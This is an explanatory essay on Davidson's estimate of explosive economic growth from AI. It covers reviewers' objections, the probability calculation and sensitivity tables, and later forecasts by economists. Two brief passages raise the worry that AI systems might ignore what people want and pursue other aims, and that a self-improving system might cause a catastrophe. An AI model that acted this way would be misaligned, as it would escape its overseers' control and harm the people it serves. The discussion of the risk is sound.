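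Ben Garfinkel, who proposed that growth rose only once, disputed the historical record. His essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports "very little empirical support" for a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one source. Kremer used those figures to estimate how strongly population growth rises with population, so the objection also weakens his evidence for the feedback loop. Jones thought his own objection held whether growth rose smoothly or in one jump.

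### How long the growth would have to last

Jones also considered 30 percent annual growth in income per person. He calculated that it would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (at exactly 30 percent, the figure is about 700). American income is now only 100 times the starvation level, so those 25 years would need to produce about ten times as much progress as all of human history, which includes the invention of airplanes, MRI machines and smartphones.

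Davidson replied that much early progress went into feeding more people instead of raising incomes. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, income per person rose very little, while population grew by orders of magnitude. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would bring as much progress as the last 100 years.

Jones agreed that this was a fair point and that his 25 years were arbitrary. He said it mattered more how long the growth lasted. After a century at 30 percent, income per person would be about 250 billion times its starting level, which he considered practically the same as infinity. He found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible.

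Davidson agreed that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last, and he counts any period of more than ten years in his probability estimate, which brings the two positions closer together. A decade of 30 percent growth multiplies output about 14-fold, so the practical question is whether AI could raise output that much, not whether it could make everyone 1,000 times richer.

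### Catching up with the rich

Davidson also told Jones, as he told Vollrath, that most people are far poorer than the richest. If AI raised average income 100-fold within 18 years, from about $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some people already consume, growth would average 30 percent a year without much new infrastructure.

Jones considered this a different argument from the growth models, which are about the most advanced economies. Most countries are poor because they don't use technology that already exists. Economists usually explain this by weak property rights, corruption, political instability and conflict, and Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems. He said the same about poverty and inequality within the United States. But he granted that faster growth would be more achievable if AI did solve poor countries' problems.

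Davidson replied that he believed differences in skills, as measured by cognitive tests, explain much of the variation in income between countries. Highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn salaries not far below those in rich countries. If AI could supply such skills in large quantities, output in poor countries should rise a lot. The published exchange ends with this reply.

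The salaries are weaker evidence than they seem, because specialists can earn a great deal when a country has only a few of them but could not if it had a million. Catching up also accounts for less than half of the growth in Davidson's example, since reaching the American average takes only about seven of the 18 years. Raising everyone from there to $1 million would require about 17-fold growth, and Jones's doubts about growth in advanced economies apply fully to that part.

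### Old equipment and its owners

To double productivity every 2.5 years, companies would almost certainly have to replace their equipment with new kinds. Jones gave the example of aviation, which made stables and coach drivers unnecessary but needed airports, supply chains and trained crews. A technology far more productive than the airplane would need even larger changes within a few years. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would become about 700 times as large in the 25 years that an airplane might fly.

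He expected the owners of old equipment, and workers whose skills became worthless, to try to stop such changes. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Doctors and lawyers would resist AI that did their jobs. He also thought a government was unlikely to dismiss nearly all its staff in the short run, because they have powerful unions.

Davidson accepted that politics could delay growth significantly, but repeated his argument that a single permissive region would be enough. He also suggested that AI could do most of the work in medicine or law while a qualified person gives formal approval. Jones answered that any task left to the doctor becomes a bottleneck.

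How much this bottleneck matters depends on how long the approval takes. If it takes a twentieth of the time a doctor now spends on a patient, each doctor could treat up to 20 times as many patients. Fast growth would also make it cheaper to compensate the owners of old equipment. If an economy's capital is worth three years of output, then after ten years of 30 percent growth that capital is worth less than three months of the new output. But the owners would have to believe in advance that the growth would come and that the government would pay them.

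### Infinite productivity in half the tasks

Jones considered the objection about bottlenecks sufficient by itself. In 2018, one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester, yet this had little effect on GDP because corn is now so cheap. Jones expected the same to happen to services that AI provides.

Davidson replied that skilled intellectual work is scarce, so making it plentiful should raise output substantially before its share of spending shrinks. He argued that AI systems as capable as the best human experts could offer as much medical advice, teaching, therapy and business consulting as people wanted. They could also guide plumbers and factory workers on the job, and later direct robots.

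Jones saw no reason for a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. He cited a calculation for another paper, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks and income per person rises by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase when he repeated the calculation with an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, which he understood to be standard.

The difference comes from the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the same situation gives a 50 percent rise if the elasticity is about 0.37. The table uses this formula to show what each figure implies for ten years of 30 percent growth.

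| | Benjamin Jones's figure | Davidson's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output if AI is infinitely productive at half of all tasks | 1.5-fold | 4-fold |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Years of 30 percent growth this allows | 1.5 | 5 |
| Share of tasks AI must take over to allow ten years | 99% | 73% |
| The same share if workers move to the remaining tasks | 81% | 58% |

Davidson's larger figure still falls short of ten years of explosive growth if AI takes over only half of the tasks. His argument requires AI to take over more, as he acknowledged. He wrote that once people had enough services, the question would be whether AI systems could turn to something else people valued, such as extending life by centuries or building things with robots.

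The argument about delay matters less because, as in Vollrath's example, prices can fall immediately while the share of spending falls gradually. Jones was right that fast growth ends unless AI keeps taking over new tasks, but his 50 percent figure assumes that displaced workers do not move to the remaining work. If they could all move and were equally productive there, income would triple.

### More machines for the same journey

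Even if AI could do every task, Jones doubted that building more machines would raise the output of each task. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone to work twice as fast, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Faster commutes would require inventing a faster way to travel. He thought the same was true of restaurant meals and fixing broken bones.

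This objection goes further than the one about essential human tasks. In models of full automation, enough machines can multiply every kind of output, so growth is fast even if technology stops improving. If Jones is right about large parts of the economy, those parts would need new inventions as well as more machines to grow that fast. Davidson did not answer the travel example directly, but his reply about AI doing research applies to it.

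Jones was also skeptical about AI's effect on research. Computers already help researchers in many ways, yet growth had not accelerated during the digital revolution. AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experiments, because any set of facts fits infinitely many theories and only new facts can distinguish between them. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would wait a long time for the results.

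He also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general intellectual work. AI companies now use such systems for much of their own research, which weakens this part of his case. The point about experiments does not depend on how capable the AI is. Philip Trammell, who reviewed a draft of Davidson's study, is now working on a similar question. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell* page, he is studying how far research depends on experiments that people must do one after another, compared with inputs they could increase quickly once research is automated.

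### A pond of ideas and a limit to consumption

Another reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the study and some background reading, found Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable". The reviewer saw a positive probability that AI would cause explosive growth "at least for some time", but doubted that such growth could last.

The reviewer considered semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, the most plausible explanation of past growth, including the change around the industrial revolution. In the reviewer's example, research is like fishing in a pond with a large but finite number of ideas. AI does all the fishing, while people are still needed to make objects. If the AI is intelligent enough to keep catching ideas at a high and constant rate, growth rises above 2 percent. Asked whether it would pass 30 percent, the reviewer answered "why not?" and sided with the ignorance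 story.

Aghion and colleagues studied the same case, in which research is automated and humans do the production. Bloom and co-authors' estimate implies that at 30 percent growth, the research effort needed would rise 2.3-fold every year, but output, which pays for it, would rise only 1.3-fold. Each dollar would therefore have to buy about 74 percent more research every year, or roughly 250 times as much after a decade. AI algorithms have recently improved faster than that, so a surge is possible, but only if those improvements continue. The reviewer's assumption of a constant catch already includes this condition.

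To estimate how long explosive growth could last, the reviewer asked how much a person could consume. The reviewer's rough upper limit was $4 billion a year, about the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018. Average world income in 2017 was about $23,000, adjusted for price differences between countries. At 30 percent growth, average income would reach this limit in about 46 years. If population also rose to 15 billion, an estimate of how many people the earth can support, it would still take less than 50 years, and with 100 billion people about 56. At 2 percent growth, it would take 600 to 800 years.

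The reviewer found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but did not find the long-run projections of ever-faster growth very plausible. Once people had all they could use, they might want more variety instead, and innovation could continue without raising GWP per person.

The result depends heavily on the limit assumed for consumption. Gates did not spend the money he added to his wealth, so $4 billion is weak evidence of how much one person can consume. If the limit were $1 million a year, everyone would reach it after 14 years of 30 percent growth. Davidson replied, and the reviewer agreed, that better technology might raise consumption further without using more resources, so growth could last longer than this calculation suggests.

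The reviewer raised two other issues that the growth models leave out. Companies mainly want to cut labor costs, which may increase inequality, so some economists, including the reviewer, have considered how governments could steer innovation toward technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Successful steering would keep people essential to production and so tend to prevent explosive growth. But if replacing workers could bring everyone to the highest useful level of consumption within a few decades, the reviewer thought governments might do better to allow it and redistribute income during the transition.

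The reviewer's other issue was control, because the models assume that people own the output and decide what to produce. The reviewer asked when AI systems that produced the new ideas would think of ignoring what people want. The systems might then look for ideas that serve aims other than growth.

### What reviewers have published since

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses a different model of production. It treats all production as physical action, which needs energy and information. Hardware, meaning physical labor, machines and computing equipment, supplies the energy. Software, meaning human intellectual work and computer programs, including AI, supplies the information. Neither can easily make up for a lack of the other.

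*The Hardware-Software Framework* argues that people's intellectual work and computer programs still complement each other because programs cannot yet do some intellectual tasks. They would become substitutes once AI could do every intellectual task the economy depends on, which the essay gives as a reason to doubt that growth will stay slow.

But the model also limits what intelligence can achieve by itself. If, for illustration, hardware and software count equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited software with the same hardware would only double output. Further growth would depend on how fast people and machines could build more hardware. This supports Davidson's view that explosive growth needs rapid progress in robotics as well as in AI.

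Trammell (2025) says his answer has changed in many ways over five years but is similar in outline. He thinks that with little regulation and no world-destroying conflict, sufficiently advanced AI is much more likely than not to eventually push GWP growth above 10 percent a year. He chose that threshold because several East Asian countries sustained growth of about 10 percent for long periods, the fastest catch-up growth on record. Because they could copy technology, their growth depended mainly on how quickly they could accumulate capital. He also considers much faster growth plausible.

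Trammell has also studied how well statistics would show explosive growth. In August 2026 he and three co-authors estimated that official figures understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. An error of that size is too small to hide explosive growth, but it slightly weakens the argument that computing has had no visible effect on growth. According to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028, which would be as large as the usual growth of American income per person.

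Trammell and Korinek published a new version of their literature review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that AI in production "typically" speeds up growth. In the new one, they give the stronger finding about full automation of production and add that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

### Where the reviewers disagreed with Davidson

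Three reviewers each disputed an assumption behind the case for explosive growth. Garfinkel rejected the claim that growth accelerated smoothly over a long period before the industrial revolution. Benjamin Jones doubted that machines could do every task, and that adding machines would raise the output of each task. Vollrath doubted that people would keep supplying labor and capital as they became very rich. Davidson took all three objections as reasons for lower confidence but kept his conclusion. His argument from modern growth models could still hold if Garfinkel is right, but it is much weaker if Jones or Vollrath is right, because those models need production to expand as machines multiply.

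Other objections were about emphasis. Korinek wanted the argument to focus on which inputs people can accumulate, and Davidson rewrote it that way. The reviewer who calculated a limit to consumption wanted more attention to how long explosive growth would last. Jones agreed with Davidson on what the historical data show but preferred percentage points to ratios.

Reviewers broadly agreed that growth has been much faster since the nineteenth century than before, and that it could not stay at 30 percent for a century. Growiec and Davidson agreed that models of constant growth depend on exact parameter values. Reviewers disagreed partly because they were considering different conditions and growth thresholds. Jones was judging whether 30 percent growth will happen, given all the obstacles, while Trammell was judging whether growth would eventually pass 10 percent if advanced AI arrived and governments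 regulated it little. These two judgments are compatible.

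## How the report arrived at its probability

Davidson concludes in his main text that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10 percent. In an appendix, he gives his best guess as about 30 percent.

To get the floor, he multiplied two minimums. He put the chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time above 30 percent, and the chance that such AI then causes explosive growth above one-third:

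0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10

In the appendix, Davidson used best guesses of 45 and 60 percent, which multiply to 27 percent. He added about 1 point for explosive growth from some other cause and rounded the sum to 30 percent. He warned that the process involves "vague concepts and difficult judgement calls", and that on another day he might have said 15 or 60 percent. He was confident only that explosive growth, steady growth and slowing growth should each get a probability above 10 percent.

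### The calculation

In the appendix, growth means the growth of GWP per person. To count as explosive, it has to stay above 30 percent for more than ten years, starting before 2100. (Elsewhere the study uses total GWP, but world population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so the difference is small.) Davidson worked through these questions:

1. **Does the necessary AI arrive in time?** He took the virtual worker, which can do any remote job, as the necessary AI. Because growth in some models needs a few decades to reach 30 percent, he set a deadline of 2080. He gave this a probability of 45 percent.
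2. **Does such AI tend to cause explosive growth?** He put this at 80 percent.
3. **Does an obstacle that the models leave out prevent it?** He put this at 25 percent, which leaves 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, for explosive growth once the AI exists.
4. **If an obstacle does prevent it, how fast is growth by then?** He gave an 80 percent chance that growth has already passed 5 percent a year, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Large countries have grown faster than that before. But an unknown obstacle might already be slowing the richest economies.
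5. **If the AI has no tendency to cause explosive growth, what happens?** He split this case evenly between steady and slowing growth, because very capable AI might at least keep growth from falling.
6. **If the AI does not arrive by 2080, what happens?** He gave explosive growth from some other cause 2 percent. Otherwise he expected growth to slow with a probability of 65 percent. He had started from the 75 percent he gives to semi-endogenous theory, and took off 10 points because less capable AI might still raise growth.

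Multiplying along each branch reproduces his final figures almost exactly. The table counts growth that an obstacle holds below 5 percent as steady growth.

| Growth of GWP per person this century | Points from cases with a virtual worker by 2080 | Points from cases without one | Total | Davidson's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% for more than 10 years | 27.0 | 1.1 | 28% | 30% |
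| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 7.2 | 0 | 7% | 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% | 6.3 | 18.9 | 25% | 25% |
| Below 1.5% | 4.5 | 35.0 | 40% | 40% |

Slowing growth is therefore the most likely single outcome in the report. Almost all of its probability comes from cases in which the AI does not arrive.

The 80 percent for question 2 is the weight Davidson gave to idea-based theories of growth over accumulation theories. In idea-based theories, income per person ultimately rises because research improves technology, while in accumulation theories it rises because people build up machines and skills. Davidson favored idea-based theories partly because they can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. He also cited estimates, such as Fernald and Jones's, that technology accounts for most growth.

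Many accumulation theories, like the idea-based ones, predict explosive growth with AI robots, so he raised the figure to 90 percent. He then cut it to 80 because existing theories may all fail in an economy where capital can replace labor entirely. He wrote that most of the remaining 20 percent reflects this possibility, but the cut from 90 to 80 accounts for only about half of it.

Davidson thought several of his choices tended to lower his estimate. He expected a virtual worker to bring explosive growth within years, which would make 2080 too early a deadline for developing one. He would have put the chance of explosive growth given such AI at about 75 percent instead of 60 if he had judged it directly, without dividing it into parts. He also considered 5 to 10 percent a reasonable chance of explosive growth from another cause. Using 75 percent and 10 percent together would raise the total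 from 28 to 39 percent.

### The chance that the AI arrives by 2080

The 45 percent comes from three sources, none of which is about economic growth.

| Source | Low figure for 2080 | Middle figure | High figure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors | 30% | 45% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when the necessary computing power becomes affordable | 40% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 |
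| Davidson's earlier study of comparable historical developments | 4% | 15% | 30% | 0.15 |

The low and high survey figures come from different wordings of a question about the same kind of event. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers imply a probability of about 60 percent by 2080. Others estimated when people could build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply. Their answers gave about 25 percent by 2075, which Davidson extended to 30 percent by 2080. He averaged the two 2080 figures, as he explains in a footnote to the copy on Open Philanthropy's archived website. The large gap between them suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

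He did not use Cotra's middle figure of 70 percent as it stood. Within her framework he preferred about 50 percent, mainly because he gave less weight to paths on which developers can train powerful AI with relatively short tasks. The weighted average is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

He also doubted that human-level analytic and scientific skill would be enough without human-level robotics, but in the main calculation he assumed that a virtual worker would quickly lead to the necessary robots. His doubt about robots therefore lowers the chance that the AI arrives but doesn't change the 60 percent.

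About four-fifths of the 44 percent comes from Cotra's framework. Without it, the other two sources would average 30 percent, and the probability of explosive growth would fall from 28 to 19 percent.

Forecasts have since moved earlier. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate is that AI will outperform people at all tasks by 2047, 33 years before Davidson's deadline. In 2017, the question about tasks produced the earlier dates, so this figure is probably at the early end of what such surveys would give.

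Karger and colleagues also asked their respondents how capable AI would be by 2030. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. This is close to the virtual worker, though it requires only most tasks, not all of them. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 percent, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 12.6 percent. These figures are for 2030, fifty years before Davidson's deadline. Someone who accepts them would find it hard to defend 45 percent by 2080 as a best guess, because that would leave only about 31 points for the following half century.

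### How the objections enter

In an appendix, Davidson rates the objections that earlier sections describe. The table gives his ratings and shows where each objection can affect the calculation. He states some of these links himself, and the others follow from how he defined the questions.

| Objection | Rating | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| No industry that could dominate the economy is growing explosively | Partly convincing | Makes explosive growth before 2040 less likely, with little effect on the chance by 2100 |
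| Nobody has confirmed the growth models | Partly convincing | Lowers the chance that AI tends to cause explosive growth |
| Past automation did not speed up growth | Partly convincing | Raises the level of AI required |
| People keep some essential tasks | Partly convincing | Raises the level of AI required |
| Some tasks have physical limits | Partly convincing | Part of the 25 percent for obstacles |
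| Regulation, materials or slow experiments limit growth | Partly convincing | Part of the 25 percent for obstacles |
| Research keeps getting harder | Unconvincing in the main text, partly convincing in the appendix | None, since the models already include it |
| Growth of 30 percent has no precedent | Unconvincing | None |
| The models predict infinite output | Unconvincing | None |

He rated each objection to using ancient data separately. He was partly convinced by the objections that the old figures are unreliable, that GWP growth is no longer accelerating, and that this is even clearer in frontier growth. He was only slightly convinced by the objections that the long-run models ignore today's growth rate, give ancient data too much weight, and fail for the period before farming. These objections weaken the historical support for idea-based theories.

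The estimate is weakest in its treatment of essential tasks. Davidson defined the AI robot scenario so that machines can do every job, which assumes away the objection about essential tasks. That objection can return only if the virtual worker does not lead to such robots, or as one of the unforeseen obstacles. The 25 percent for obstacles then has to cover regulation, scarce materials, slow experiments, customers who insist on human workers, and people who save less as they become rich. If these five were independent and equally likely, each would have a chance of less than 6 percent.

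Davidson found none of the objections entirely convincing, but he wrote that together they shift his confidence from the explosive growth story toward the ignorance story.

### What not knowing can justify

According to the ignorance story, economists don't know why growth rose over 10,000 years or why it has since been steady in the richest countries. Davidson concluded that someone who accepts this story should give some weight to continued steady growth, some to another acceleration and some to a pattern that neither of the other two stories predicts.

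This argument puts the burden of proof on critics who call explosive growth practically impossible. Davidson puts the chance of developing such AI at 45 percent. A critic who accepts that figure must be at least 98 percent confident that the AI would not cause explosive growth to keep the total probability below 1 percent. If the chance of developing the AI is 90 percent, the critic must be about 99 percent confident. Few people have evidence strong enough to justify that confidence, since no such economy has ever existed.

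Ignorance does not justify 10 percent either, because it is also compatible with 2 percent or 15 percent. If tenfold rises in the growth rate happen at random, the two in the last 7,000 years imply a chance of about 2 percent by 2100. If such rises happen once in 500 years on average, the chance is about 15 percent. The steady growth since 1900 hardly helps to choose between these rates, because 120 years without a rise would happen 97 percent of the time at the lower rate and 79 percent of the time at the higher one.

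Davidson gave a 2 percent probability to explosive growth without a virtual worker, which covers simulations of human brains, radical biotechnology and causes nobody has identified. He compared our position on unidentified causes to that of an economist in 1600, who could not have imagined the industrial revolution. He kept their probability low because he trusted theories in which past acceleration came from a growing number of minds, and only AI or a similar technology could repeat that increase. Even the 5 to 10 percent he considered reasonable does not exceed 10 percent. His claim of more than 10 percent therefore depends on the specific argument about AI, and he said he gives more weight to the theory behind it than to the ignorance story.

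A critic can still object that the argument amounts to claiming that this time is different. Davidson partly agreed, since he was predicting that research on AI would eventually have far greater returns than research has had over the last century. But he argued that he was also predicting the return of the old feedback loop between output and workers. Which description is better depends on how strong the evidence is that this loop drove past growth, and Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data apply directly to that evidence.

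### Which number matters most

The whole calculation reduces to one line. If a is the chance that the AI arrives in time, c is the chance that it then causes explosive growth, and w is the chance of explosive growth without it, then

P = a·c + (1 − a)·w

The table keeps w at 2 percent and varies the other two.

| Chance that the AI arrives by 2080 | c = 5% | c = 33% | c = 60% | c = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
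| 15% (Davidson's earlier study) | 2% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 45% (his best guess) | 3% | 16% | 28% | 35% |
| 70% (Cotra's middle figure) | 4% | 24% | 43% | 53% |
| 90% (Cotra's high figure) | 5% | 30% | 54% | 68% |

Within the range that Davidson considered in 2021, AI's arrival date affected the result most. Replacing the figure from his earlier study with Cotra's middle figure raises the result from 11 to 43 percent, while raising c from his floor of one-third to 75 percent raises it only from 16 to 35. The arrival date hardly changes the result for someone who thinks AI would almost never cause explosive growth, as the column for 5 percent shows.

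The earlier someone expects the AI to arrive, the more the result depends on c. If they are already 90 percent sure that it will arrive by 2080, the result is close to c, and further evidence that it is coming can add only a few points. The remaining disagreement is about economics, including essential tasks, obstacles and what people want to buy. Davidson studied the growth models behind c in detail, but he did little research before choosing the 25 percent chance for obstacles. If that chance were 50 percent, his best guess would fall from 28 to 19 percent.

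### Conditions attached to the figures

The figures assume that civilization does not collapse from any cause, according to a reply to a reader's question. They do allow for AI reshaping society in some unexpected way that prevents growth, which counts among the unforeseen obstacles. The assumption makes little difference unless collapse is quite likely. With a 10 percent chance of collapse before any explosive growth begins, the 28 percent probability would fall to about 25 percent.

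Another reader doubted that GDP would be a useful measure in many possible futures. An AI system might improve itself with modest computing power and cause a catastrophe before it visibly affected the economy. AI would then have extreme effects without explosive growth, as on Korinek's second island. The system might instead earn enormous sums first, in which case output would grow very fast shortly before the same catastrophe.

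### What economists have forecast since

No later source in wide use gives a probability directly comparable to Davidson's 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, which Karger and colleagues summarize as roughly 50 percent, assumes that the AI arrives. Combined with Davidson's other figures, it would give an overall probability of 24 percent. Potlogea and Ho warned against near-certainty either way, such as probabilities below 1 percent or above 99 percent, but gave no estimate of their own. They found it increasingly hard to understand confident skepticism, which they considered the dominant view among economists.

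Karger and colleagues gathered the most detailed evidence on what economists think. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast American GDP growth with and without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. The table shows their median forecasts of average yearly growth in 2045–2049.

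| Group | No assumption about AI | AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030 | Typical 10th to 90th percentile in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These answers conflict almost directly with Davidson's 60 percent. In the rapid scenario, the economy has about 20 years to respond to very capable AI, the same interval he allowed between 2080 and 2100. Yet at least half of the economists put the chance of growth above 7 percent, let alone 30 percent, at 10 percent or less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the economists' median forecasts for the American economy in 2050 are 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their forecasts that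 assume nothing about AI. Ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply the economy's size by about 14.

The survey also weakens one of Davidson's reasons for discounting the 2018 survey of growth experts, which was that those experts had received no information about AI. This time respondents read a detailed description of what the AI could do and spent an average of about eight hours on the questions, but they still forecast nothing close to explosive growth.

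The survey by Karger and colleagues has several limits. It asked about the United States rather than the world, and it described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3 percent) completed it. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped the extreme ends of the combined distributions at that level. The published results therefore cannot show how much probability anyone gave to 30 percent growth.

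Davidson had listed the question of why experts rule out explosive growth first among his suggestions for further research. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the reasons economists gave in 2025 and 2026:

- Electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity, and AI may too.
- Power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and energy and chips are scarce.
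- An aging population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change will hold growth back.
- No developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent.
- Many people may leave the workforce, which would reduce output.

Davidson had already considered the lack of precedent and found it unconvincing. Slow construction is one of his obstacles, and if it deserves a probability above 25 percent, his estimate is too high. The points about aging and people leaving work count against explosive growth only if the economy still needs those people, which suggests that some respondents were imagining AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, even in the rapid scenario. Respondents in the top fifth of forecasts for 2030 expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such problems. Some of them also doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

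Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Other estimates they cite also differ widely. The Wharton Budget Model, which assumes modest effects from AI, projects that American GDP will be only 3.7 percent higher in 2075 than it would otherwise be. In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy where AI can do most people's work, productivity growth could exceed 18 percent a year while wages collapse.
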